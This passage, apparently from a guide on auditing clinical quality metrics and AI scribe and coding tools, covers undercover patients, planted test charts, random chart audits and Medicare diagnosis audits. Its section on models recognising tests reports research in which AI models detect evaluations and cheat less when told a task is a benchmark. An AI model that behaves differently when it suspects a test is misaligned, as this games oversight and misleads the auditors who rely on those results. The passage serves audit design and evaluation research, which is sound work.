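Fox and colleagues tested the products without patient records, which probably increased the number of invented names and dates. Excluding these errors lowers the rate to 24.8%. The reviewer's strictness affects the rate far more. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%, while a model told to judge the notes as in an informal read before signing found errors in 96.5%. An auditor should therefore write down what counts as an error before reading any notes, and use the same definition when comparing years.

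No doctor had corrected these drafts, so the study can't show how many errors would survive in a signed chart. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors reviewed notes from real visits, but they rated only 356 of 7,545 notes, all of them their own. A doctor who overlooks an error when signing may well overlook it again when rating. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports on a comparison in which AI notes did worse than human ones, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, though even a well-organised note can describe an examination that never took place.

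Telephone calls are also an unusually easy case, because nobody can examine a patient by phone, whereas a recording of a face-to-face visit misses any silent examination. Even for simulated medication histories, where much of the information is on the packaging, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that accuracy was 98% with video and 81% with sound alone. A person in the room can see what the microphone misses, though not everything:

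| Statement in the note | What the observer records | What may escape the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation reassessed | Which checks the doctor made, and when | A glance at the monitor; a later visit to the bedside |
| Risks of a drug discussed | Who raised the subject and what they covered | A conversation in the corridor or by phone |
| Infection first suspected at 2.10 pm | When anyone first mentioned it aloud | A suspicion that nobody voiced |
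| Antibiotics started at 3.05 pm | When the infusion began to run | Nothing, if the observer's watch matches the hospital's clock |

The observer should complete this record before seeing the note, and someone else should compare the two. If the hospital saves the scribe's drafts, the comparison can also show where a false statement came from. If an examination is missing from the observer's record but appears in both the draft and the signed note, the scribe introduced it and the doctor didn't remove it. If it appears only in the signed note, someone added it after the draft.

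If observers attend shifts without knowing whether drafting is on, the randomised on-off test can also show whether the scribe has made notes less accurate. If they confirm 55% of documented examinations without the scribe and 40% with it, the scribe is probably adding examinations that never happened. If they confirm 55% on both kinds of shift, the scribe has not made the notes less accurate, but any measure that counts documented examinations as care delivered still includes many that never took place.

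## Undercover patients and planted test cases

A *standardised patient* is a trained actor who presents a scripted case whose correct handling the auditor knows in advance. If the actor visits undercover, the auditor can compare what the doctor did with what the doctor should have done, and both with the doctor's note. An observer at a real patient's bedside also sees what the doctor does, but can't be sure what is wrong with the patient, so they can't easily tell what the doctor missed.

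In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sorted every task in their scripts into four groups. The last column of the table shows what a reader would conclude from the note alone.

| Did the doctor do it? | Is it in the note? | Label | Conclusion from the note alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct | Done |
| Yes | No | Undocumented | Missed |
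| No | No | Unperformed | Missed |
| No | Yes | Fictitious | Done |

A chart reader can't tell a record of care that was given from a fictitious entry. Gamed metrics depend on fictitious entries, which can be common. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), a systematic review, includes a comparison of medical records with standardised patients' accounts. The records listed 70% of the necessary actions that doctors had taken and 36% of the necessary actions they had skipped.

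### Secret recordings of 105 visits

*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 doctors with recordings that undercover patients had secretly made of the same visits. Of the 636 errors, 455 were findings the doctors had left out and 181, or about 1.7 per note, were findings they had recorded with no basis in the visit. Nine in ten notes contained at least one error.

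Because of these errors, the note justified a higher billing level than the recording did in 21 visits and a lower one in four. Forty visits qualified for level 4, the second-highest level for an office visit, based on the notes, but only 23 did based on the recordings.

All the doctors worked for the US veterans' health service, which pays its doctors a salary, so personal profit is an unlikely explanation, and habit and ready-made text seem more likely. Weiner and colleagues point out that the sample is too small and specific to give a general error rate. Some of the 181 may have been silent examinations that the recorder missed, so a checklist that the actor fills in after the visit is a useful second record.

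### Running an undercover visit

Schwartz and colleagues sent actors on 217 visits to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey between 2017 and 2019. Most of the steps below follow their procedure, with additions for hospitals that use AI.

1. Write the script. It needs the patient's history, answers to likely questions and a list of what a good doctor would do. The New Jersey scripts dealt with diabetes and back pain, and gave doctors openings to screen for depression or help the patient stop smoking. They tested things that ordinary metrics miss, such as whether the doctor followed the guidelines on quitting or just said "quit".
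2. Get consent from the institution, and preferably from the doctors. In New Jersey, 59 of 64 clinicians agreed to receive four undercover visits over 18 months, without knowing when.
3. Train the actors. The New Jersey actors had eight hours of training in person. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* (2025) describes a longer programme in Pakistan, where 32 members of the public trained over two months and 23 went on to make visits. They also learned how to avoid injections, intrusive tests and swallowing medicines.
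4. Set up the record. One member of staff at each practice knew about the visits, helped to book them and made sure that the actors were seen although they had no insurance. This person should not work for the quality department. Where AI tools read the chart, it also needs a plausible past, because few real patients arrive with an empty one.
5. Conceal the visit. The actor behaves like any other patient and carries a hidden recorder, if local law allows it.
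6. Score the visit against the list from step 1. The New Jersey team treated forms from the waiting room as part of the visit. Otherwise, a depression questionnaire that the patient had filled in on paper would have looked like an invention in the note.
7. Remove the case. The member of staff sent the note to the researchers and then blanked the record so that it could not enter billing or quality figures. A hospital should also cancel any prescriptions, tests and referrals, and keep the visit out of the data that its AI vendors train on.

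Each clinician received two visits, then a report and a coaching call, then two more visits. The share of expected tasks they performed rose from 46% to 56%, but fictitious entries fell only from 18% to 16%. No comparison group received visits without feedback, so other factors may have contributed to both changes.

Undercover patients are poorly suited to auditing a hospital's sepsis score. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, rule them out for conditions with visible physical signs, and an actor cannot fake low blood pressure. An actor in an emergency department also takes up time that a critically ill patient may need, and the American College of Emergency Physicians opposes "fictitious patients" for that reason. Auditors can use undercover visits to check counselling, screening and routine examinations in clinics, but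 they need planted charts for sepsis.

### What doctors know and what they do

The economist Jishnu Das and his colleagues have sent undercover patients to thousands of health-care providers in India. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* (Kwan et al., 2018) covers 2,602 of these visits, made to a representative sample of private providers in one of India's richest cities and one of its poorest. The providers included doctors with a standard medical degree, practitioners of traditional medicine and people with no qualification. Actors presented four cases that differed in the stage of tuberculosis and the certainty of the diagnosis. The paper reports little difference in quality of care between the two cities.

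An earlier study by the team, which tested the method on tuberculosis, also measured the "know-do gap", the difference between what providers said they would do for a textbook case and what they did when an actor came in with it. The gap was large, so providers often knew the right steps but did not take them. A test of their knowledge would have missed this, and more training might not have fixed it. Similarly, an AI tool's high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of what it does in a clinic.

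Because every provider faces the same case, nobody can blame a poor result on sicker patients. But Kwan and colleagues warn that actors describe their symptoms clearly, while many real patients give a confused account that can mislead a doctor. Results from actors may therefore overstate how well providers do with real patients.

### How often clinicians spot the actors

Published detection rates for undercover patients are low, though they depend on how researchers ask. Three studies in the 2009 review put the rate at about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2024), ten students posed as patients on Chinese telemedicine platforms and the rate was zero, but that counts only suspicions that doctors voiced.

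After each visit, Schwartz and colleagues emailed the clinician to reveal that a recent patient had been an actor and to ask whether the clinician had suspected it. Clinicians said yes for 19 visits and no for 73, and did not answer for the other 125. They therefore reported suspicion in 9% of all visits, or 21% of those with an answer. Hindsight may have inflated these rates, since it is easy to remember a suspicion after hearing that it was right. Clinicians who had suspected an actor did not perform measurably better, which is reassuring but rests on only 19 visits.

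### Scripted visits for an AI scribe

A script is particularly useful for testing an ambient scribe, because the auditor knows in advance what the note should contain. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 test of two scribes at the simulation centre of the US veterans' health service. Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients, with both products running. Some scenarios included a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions to make them more difficult.

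The specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50 for quality. They complained of invented examination findings and wrong billing codes. One note listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. Neither product could read the patient's earlier records, and both have probably improved since then.

Ratings like these don't make full use of the script. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested a model that is now very old, but its scoring method is better suited to an audit. For each of 14 acted visits, two clinical experts used the storyboard and the transcript to list what the note should contain, and the team scored the AI's notes against that list. An auditor should also list things that did not happen and must not appear in the note, such as an examination the doctor was told to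 skip or a risk nobody discussed.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) describes a rollout that relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the algorithms are proprietary, so only the tools' output can be judged. An auditor who has scripted the visit needs only that output, because it can be compared with the script.

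Simulated visits test only the scribe, while an undercover visit to a working clinic also tests whether the doctor corrects the draft. The actor's recording also remains available if the vendor deletes its own. *Unannounced standardized patients* (2014), which describes a programme inside one health system, recommends the method for comparing performance over time. A hospital could send actors with the same script before and after it installs a scribe. If fictitious entries rose from 18% to 30%, for example, the scribe would be the first possible cause to investigate.

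### Planted charts

Coding and scoring tools read charts, so an auditor can test them with a planted chart and doesn't need an actor. Suppose an invented patient's record shows a suspected infection, inflammation and organ trouble by 1.20 pm, and antibiotics at 4.40 pm. The antibiotics are 20 minutes past the three-hour limit, so the case fails SEP-1. If the hospital's scoring process records it as a pass, the auditor has found a *false pass*, a case recorded as meeting the standard when it did not.

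Such a chart can test the coding tool and the scorer, but not prompts to doctors, since no doctor treats the patient. The auditor must keep the list of planted charts where the tools can't read it, and the hospital must remove those charts before it sends a bill or submits its quality data. A bill for an invented patient would be a false claim, whatever its purpose.

Planting test cases is riskier in triage queues, which decide who gets seen first, because an invented emergency can push a real patient down the list. Running the tool on a copy of the queue is safer. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008) reports a test of human telephone triage in which trained callers rang Dutch out-of-hours centres from home, posing as patients. A panel of family doctors had agreed that self-care advice was reasonable in four of the seven cases and that the other three patients should be seen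 that evening. This mix is worth copying because a tool that marks everyone as urgent would get a perfect score on a test made up only of emergencies.

Auditors learn the most from planted charts that come in pairs, identical except for one feature the metric rewards. Researchers have long used matched pairs to detect discrimination in housing and hiring. Kwan and colleagues suggest a medical version, in which some providers see an actor who demands antibiotics and others see one who doesn't.

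For SEP-1, the auditor could write 50 pairs of charts with the same nurse's note of a suspected infection and the same abnormal readings. In one chart of each pair, antibiotics arrive ten minutes before the deadline, and in the other, ten minutes after it. Sepsis starts at the same time in both, so the scorer should give both the same start time. Suppose it gives different times in 12 pairs, and in 11 of them the chart with late antibiotics gets the later start. If the differences were random, this would happen in at least 11 of the 12 pairs about 0.3% of the time (13 in 4,096). The scorer is then almost certainly letting the result influence the start time. Someone who reviewed only the late charts might have found each of those start times defensible.

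A similar pair could test a coding tool, with one chart for an insurer that pays more for sicker patients and an identical chart for an insurer that doesn't.

### When the model recognises the test

The main weakness of planted cases is that an AI model may recognise them. When a doctor spots an actor, the auditor loses one visit. But if all the planted charts share some odd feature, a tool that detects it can treat them all differently from real charts.

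*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. But a model can suspect a test without acting on it. Anthropic's own audits found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little or nothing about how those choices changed.

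A small experiment suggests that an AI system may behave differently when it is told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

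*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description shifted its success rate in the opposite direction from a wrong one. These findings may be compatible with peralice's result, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

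Neither experiment involved clinical software, and a simple AI scribe may never consider whether a visit is real. Still, hospitals should expect the products they buy to include the newest models. An auditor can't assume that a tool will do better on planted cases than on real ones, because a model that guesses the purpose wrongly may do worse than usual. Hiding what the audit measures may also matter more than hiding that an audit exists. Fifty charts that all test a ten-minute difference in antibiotic timing reveal the purpose, so the auditor should spread them over several months among charts written for other purposes.

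Planted cases have to resemble the hospital's ordinary cases. The easiest way to do this is to start from real charts, remove everything that could identify the patient and change only the details that the test needs, leaving in the typing errors, copied paragraphs and irrelevant old results. Before using the charts, the auditor can mix 50 of them with 50 real ones and ask an experienced coder and a separate AI model to pick out the fakes. Someone guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 right, so if either gets 80, the charts need more work. Four leading models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling one set of artificial coding sessions from real ones, so this standard was attainable then. Newer models may be harder to fool.

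Even a convincing fake covers only the situations that its author thought of. OpenAI faces the same problem with its own models, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, adversarial audits and monitoring of real use. A hospital likewise needs to audit a random sample of real cases. If a coding tool adds unsupported diagnoses to 4% of planted charts and 11% of real ones, and the same people judged both by the same rules, the auditor should trust the 11% figure and find out what made the planted charts different.

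## Random audits of charts and cases

Planted charts test a tool only on situations that an auditor thought of. To find out how often a published score is wrong, someone has to reread a sample of real cases that the hospital had no say in choosing. For example, the hypothetical group now reports that 3,600 of its 4,000 SEP-1 cases passed.

### Drawing the sample

The *sampling frame* is the full list of cases from which the auditor draws. The 10,000 yearly visits with a blood-culture order, taken from the untouched copy of the raw data, are a better frame than the 4,000 SEP-1 cases. The SEP-1 list omits septic patients whom the coding tool labelled as having pneumonia. The larger list contains those 4,000 cases and another 6,000 visits that the group left out of the measure, most of them rightly.

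Before telling anyone about the audit, the auditor should freeze this frame by saving the list of cases, the reported result for each case and the current charts, and by sending a hash of the file to an outsider. An earlier announcement would give people and software time to revise the submitted answers and tidy the charts, for instance by adding late entries to a note. Reviewers may still read entries added after the freeze if they can see the date of each one.

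The auditor then draws the sample with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sample, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. The auditor should commit in advance to using a public number that nobody controls, such as the next national lottery result, as the seed. Otherwise, the auditor could try fifty seeds and record only the one that gave the most favorable result. One simple method is to calculate H(seed ‖ case number) for every case, where H is again a hash function, sort the cases by the results, and take as many as needed from the top.

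The auditor should also stratify, which means drawing separately from reported passes, reported failures and cases outside the measure. That last group includes patients whom a note about palliative care or a transfer removed. Here is how an audit of 370 charts might turn out:

| Group | Cases | Charts read | Errors found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 3,600 | 180 | 18 really failed | 360 false passes |
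| Reported failures | 400 | 40 | 4 really passed | 40 wrongly failed |
| Outside the measure | 6,000 | 150 | 3 belonged in it and failed | 120 missing failures |

The corrected score is 3,280 passes (3,600 − 360 + 40) out of 4,120 cases, or about 80% instead of 90%. An auditor who read only the passes would have estimated 81%, which is close only because the other two errors nearly cancel out. One who read only the failures would have raised the score to 91%. Dividing the 25 errors by 370 would be meaningless, since the auditor read one in 20 of the passes and one in 40 of the cases outside the measure. All of these estimates have a margin of error, which is very wide for the estimate based on three charts.

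### Reading the charts

For each case the auditor needs the source documents: monitor readings, laboratory collection times, barcode scans, the signed notes with their earlier versions, and the scribe's draft if it still exists. The reviewers should get the whole record of the visit, because a hospital defending a pass would not choose to send pages that count against it. For example, a triage nurse's early remark about infection can start the sepsis clock.

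The deadline for submitting records should be short. Medicare gives private insurers five months to send in records for its diagnosis audits, which is reasonable because they must collect them from outside doctors. A hospital already has its own charts, so a week or two should be enough. A document that doesn't arrive should count as an error, except after events such as a flood or a major system failure. Otherwise, a hospital could withhold unfavorable records by claiming to have lost them.

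Two reviewers should then score every case separately, without seeing the reported result, the AI's answer or each other's scores. They should get the charts in mixed order so that they can't tell which group a case came from.

Their raw agreement is easy to overrate. If two reviewers each pass 90% of cases, they will agree on 82% by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

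κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 91% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The auditor should calculate kappa for the hard items as well as for the final verdict. Reviewers often disagree about when sepsis began, so kappa for that item will probably be low. A low value would mean that the reviewers need clearer rules before anyone accuses the hospital of wrongdoing.

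A third reader settles the disagreements, again without knowing which answer favours the hospital, and writes down the reason. The hospital should be able to contest a finding, but whenever auditors reread contested failures, they should also reread a random sample of the passes.

The insurer UnitedHealth paid for a review of diagnoses from its home visits to older members, which critics had accused of inflating Medicare payments. Medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses, according to *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Parduhn, 2026). The trade publication Becker's reports in *UnitedHealth* that the reviewers, from the consultancy FTI, could not validate 17 of the diagnoses from the visit records. The company then searched those patients' wider histories, and FTI confirmed 12 of the 17. All 12 may well have been genuine, but the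 second search could only raise the share of supported diagnoses, because it covered only those that FTI had not validated.

### Random or targeted selection

Random selection is fair, but when errors are rare it spends most of the budget on accurate charts. Auditors can instead target cases that look suspicious. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) compares the two approaches with data from 140 clinics in Zambia. Of these, 105 were in districts that took part in a pilot scheme, which paid clinics a bonus for each of nine maternal and child health services they reported. Surveyors recounted the services for every month of 2013 from tally sheets and registers. A clinic counted as over-reporting in a quarter if its own figures would have earned it a bonus at least 10% too high.

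| How the auditor chooses clinics | Result, depending on the quarter |
|---|---|
| At random | 15–23% |
| Half from the previous quarter's over-reporters, half from the rest | 28–37% |
| The previous quarter's over-reporters first | 39–45% |
| Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees | 77–89% |

The random draws reproduce the true rate of over-reporting. The random forest's very strong result is unreliable because Grover and colleagues gave the model both the reported and the verified counts, and an auditor doesn't have the verified counts until after the visit.

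The last row also appears to measure something different from the others. For random draws, the percentage is the share of chosen clinics that had over-reported. For the random forest, it seems to be the share of all clinics that the model classified correctly. By that measure, a rule that classified every clinic as honest would have scored 81% in the first quarter without identifying any that had over-reported.

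The figures for past over-reporters are more believable. Auditing those clinics again roughly doubled or tripled the hit rate without machine learning. Even this method requires someone to have checked every clinic the quarter before, which rarely happens outside a study.

Targeted audits can work extremely well when the auditor has a good rule for choosing cases. In May 2026 the US health department's inspector general reported on patients whose doctors had recorded an acute stroke but who had no hospital record of one in the same year. This pattern is suspicious because stroke patients almost always go to hospital. The trade association LeadingAge reports that all 97 diagnoses in the sample were unsupported.

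An audit of Humana's Louisiana business found no support for 218 of 240 sampled cases, or 91%, according to Becker's in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. Audits in this series look at diagnoses that are especially prone to miscoding, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*. The 91% is therefore the error rate for those codes at one insurer and can't be applied to all of Humana's diagnoses.

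In 2002, Audit Commission spot checks found errors at 19 of 41 English trusts and deliberate misreporting at three. These results are harder to interpret without knowing how the Commission chose the trusts. If it chose them at random, nearly half of all English trusts probably had errors in their data. If it chose trusts it already suspected, the national share was probably lower. Either way, errors were much more common than proven deliberate misreporting, so an auditor who assumes that every error is deliberate will usually be wrong.

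According to Bevan and Hood, the checks followed a National Audit Office study, which found that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At three trusts, the adjustments had gone on for about three years or longer. Five of the nine cases emerged only after outside pressure. A targeting model trained on the cases already known to the authorities would have had few examples to learn from.

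The best argument for keeping part of every audit random is that a model trained on past errors directs auditors to where errors used to be. If the model has learned to flag late changes to the sepsis start time, but the hospital's new tool raises the score by describing more patients as palliative, the targeted charts will show fewer errors every quarter while the score becomes a less accurate measure of care. Clinics may adapt too, and Grover and colleagues suggest retraining the model periodically on a fresh random sample. Clinical AI tools might also change their behavior, as Kouremetis's models did when told not to cheat, though nobody has tested this.

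The auditor should draw the random sample first, then choose the targeted cases from those that remain. The audit report should present the two sets of results separately, because only the random sample provides an estimate of the overall error rate.

### Medicare's audits of diagnoses

The largest chart audits in the United States check diagnoses, not quality scores. More than half of the people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer receives a fixed sum for each member, set higher for members with serious illnesses. This payment method rewards higher *coding intensity*, the number and severity of the diagnoses recorded for a group of patients. CMS checks the diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), in which it picks a sample of members, asks the insurer for their medical records and has coders decide whether the records support each diagnosis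 that raised the payment.

The programme has recovered very little. *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo from the acting head of CMS's audit group, cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses may lead to about $17 billion of overpayments a year. The last significant recovery came from the audit of 2007 payments. CMS has finished its audits for 2011 to 2013, which found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, but by January 2026 it had not begun to collect.

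In May 2025 CMS announced that it would expand its audits to every eligible contract and work quickly through payment years 2018 to 2024, sampling 35 to 200 members. It cut insurers' time for sending records from five months to three, and the number of records they could send for each diagnosis from five to two.

Four months later, a federal court in Texas threw out the 2023 rule that the largest recoveries depended on. The rule dealt with *extrapolation*, which means applying the error rate in a sample to every case in the sampling frame, usually to recover money. CMS had proposed extrapolation in 2010 but had never used it in a RADV audit, according to *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents insurers.

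The dispute stems from a real statistical problem. CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis using claims from traditional Medicare, which contain errors and are rarely audited. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, but one in ten diabetes codes in traditional Medicare is wrong and adds nothing. CMS will calculate that a diabetes code adds $2,700. An insurer with 100 such codes, ten of them wrong, then receives $270,000, which equals the added cost of its 90 patients who do have diabetes. If CMS takes back the money for the ten wrong codes after an audit, the insurer has $243,000 to cover $270,000 of care.

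CMS accepted this argument in 2012 and promised an offset. In 2018 it proposed to drop the offset, citing its own study, which found no effect on payments. Insurers attacked the study and CMS abandoned it. The 2023 rule still dropped the offset, on the new ground that the law did not require one in audits. The judge objected only that the public had never had a fair chance to comment on the new reasoning. The ruling did not decide whether CMS owes insurers an offset or whether it may apply the rule to past years.

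The government appealed on 21 November 2025. The case was still pending in May 2026, when America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' trade body, filed a brief supporting the ruling.

Hospital auditors face a version of the offset problem. If the hypothetical group's auditor finds that 10% of passes were false after the group adopted the AI tool, the auditor can't attribute this to the tool without auditing charts from the year before by the same rules, because 10% of those passes may have been false too.

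Despite the ruling, CMS restored the five-month deadline in a January 2026 memo and promised a new batch of audits about every three months. Under the memo, AI software will help coders read the records, but certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment. This protects insurers when the software wrongly rejects a diagnosis, but it doesn't clearly cover cases where the software wrongly accepts one and no person looks at it again. A hospital that uses AI to help its auditors should have people check a random share of what the software accepts.

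The design for the 2020 payment year followed in March. *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that CMS scores members with two predictive models and samples only from those whom at least one model places in the top quarter for expected overpayment. CMS samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 members from each contract, depending on how many qualify. Insurers had until 28 August 2026 to send their records. CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate the results or recover only the overpayments for the sampled members.

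Combining targeting with sampling limits what CMS can infer. CMS can generalize the results to the high-risk members on the list but not to the plan's other members, whose error rate remains unknown. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. For 2018 and 2019, CMS sampled from the top tenth, whereas the 2020 audits include members who looked less suspicious. The error rate could therefore fall between 2019 and 2020 even if no insurer coded more carefully.

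The inspector general runs separate audits and does extrapolate. In September 2026 it reported that Medicare had overpaid two plans by almost $180 million for 2020 and 2021, according to Parduhn (2026) in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*. HumanaChoice received $131 million of this, which Chastain (2026) describes in *HHS OIG* as a refund owed to the government. UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin received at least $46.9 million, according to Cathell (2026) in *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*. These audits, too, looked at specific diagnosis codes. Insurers dispute the inspector general's methods, and WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes the dispute as ongoing.

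On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of a wider anti-fraud rule, which would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026). CMS expects the audit changes to bring in about $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). That would be roughly half of the estimated annual overpayment, whereas RADV has collected almost nothing since its audit of 2007. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. CMS has set no date for a final rule (EconoTimes, *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal*, 2026).

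The delay has been expensive, whatever the courts decide about extrapolation. To avoid a smaller version of this delay, a hospital group can agree with its hospitals and vendors, before the first sample is drawn, on what standard the auditor will apply and how a high error rate will affect bonuses or fees.

### CMS's checks on hospital quality data

CMS also validates the quality data that hospitals report, including SEP-1. Under its rules for payments from 2024 onwards, it selects up to 200 hospitals a year at random and up to 200 more for reasons such as a failed earlier check or an abrupt change in their data. For measures scored by reading charts, each hospital sends a contractor the charts for about eight cases a quarter, within 30 days of the request. The contractor rescores the charts and compares its results with the hospital's.

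The design has several features an auditor would want, including an outside reviewer, a short deadline and random selection alongside targeted selection. A hospital that fails loses a quarter of its annual payment increase.

The test is lenient. The pass mark is 75% agreement, but a hospital passes if the upper end of the confidence interval around its score reaches that mark. A hospital that agrees with the contractor on only 20 of its 32 charts for the year can therefore still pass. The random draw also selects each of the roughly 3,000 hospitals in the programme only about once in 15 years.

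The contractor also chooses only from cases that the hospital has submitted, so it never reviews the chart of a septic patient whom the hospital coded as something else. In the worked example above, the contractor could have found the 360 false passes but not the 120 missing failures. The hypothetical group shouldn't treat a pass in CMS's validation as a substitute for its own audit, though it could reuse the contractor's definitions.

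### When AI wrote the record

Every audit in this section tests whether the record supports the claim. If an AI tool wrote the record, the record and the claim may agree and both be wrong.

Older chart audits caught sloppy paperwork. In many of the errors in Humana's Louisiana business, for example, the record showed only that the patient had a history of the condition. A coding tool connected to an AI scribe could make such errors rare by detecting the missing sentence and suggesting it before the doctor signs. The error rate would then fall whether or not the patient had the condition. A chart reader would also have accepted the many documented examinations that Berdahl and colleagues' observers could not confirm.

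RADV audits can't yet show how serious this is. The audits now under way cover payments for 2020, which are based mostly on diagnoses from 2019. Ambient scribes weren't yet common then, so auditors are reading notes that people typed or dictated. The first large RADV samples of AI-drafted notes may be years away.

UnitedHealth's review of its home visits had the same weakness, although no AI was involved. FTI first checked each diagnosis against the record of the visit that produced it. The stroke audit was much more convincing because it started from a conflict between the doctor's claim and hospital data the doctor had not written.

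An auditor can build that kind of evidence into a random chart audit by grading what supports each pass:

- **Independent:** a barcode scan, a laboratory time or another entry that no AI tool or clinician could reword.
- **Human:** text that someone typed before any AI draft appeared.
- **AI-drafted:** a sentence that the scribe wrote and a clinician signed.

A case gets the grade of its weakest required step. Of the 180 passes in the example, the reviewers upheld 162. Suppose 90 of these rest on independent evidence throughout, 12 rest on text a person typed for at least one step, and 60 rest on an AI-drafted sentence. The auditor should publish all three numbers, because reporting only that 90% of the passes were upheld would overstate how well the 60 AI-drafted cases were checked. If the share of AI-drafted cases grows from one year to the next, the chart audit is getting weaker even if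 its error rate stays flat.

Auditors should check some of those 60 cases against sources outside the chart. Grover and colleagues describe how community organisations in Benin trace a random sample of patients and ask whether they received the care that the clinic recorded. A hospital could similarly phone patients to ask whether a doctor explained a drug's risks. Phone calls are less useful for sepsis, because a patient who was confused and feverish is unlikely to remember whether anyone came back to check her circulation.

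## How many cases to audit

The number of charts an auditor needs depends on the question. A few dozen can show whether a hospital has any false passes, and a few hundred can show roughly how many. Showing that the share of false passes has changed since last year can take more than a thousand.

### Is anything wrong at all?

Suppose a share p of a hospital's recorded passes are false. A pass chosen at random is then genuine with probability 1 − p, and n such passes are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false pass is therefore

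1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of passes are false, auditing 59 charts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of finding none is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 0.05. If 1% are false, it takes 299 charts. For small rates, the number of charts needed is about 3 divided by the rate of false passes.

By the same formula, an auditor who reads 59 charts and finds no false passes can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passes are false. In the hypothetical group, however, 5% of the 3,600 passes would be 180 patients. CMS rereads 32 charts a year when it validates a hospital's data. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including an error only if at least 9% of the hospital's cases are wrong.

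This kind of audit works best for things that should never happen, such as a physical examination documented during a phone call. It works badly for matters of judgement, because reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of genuine passes have a 95% chance of reporting at least one false pass in 59 charts from a hospital that has none. Auditors who find a single apparent false pass should therefore have the chart read again before accusing anyone.

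### How many passes are false?

Take a simpler audit than the 370-chart one, in which reviewers read a random 150 of the group's 3,600 recorded passes and find that 18 are false. That is 12%, but another 150 charts would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a percentage, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

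where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of charts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 8% to 18%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 7% to 17%, which is hardly different. But if the reviewers had found no false passes, the textbook interval would have had no width at all, as if 150 charts had proved the other 3,450 correct. The Wilson interval would have run from 0% to 2.5%.

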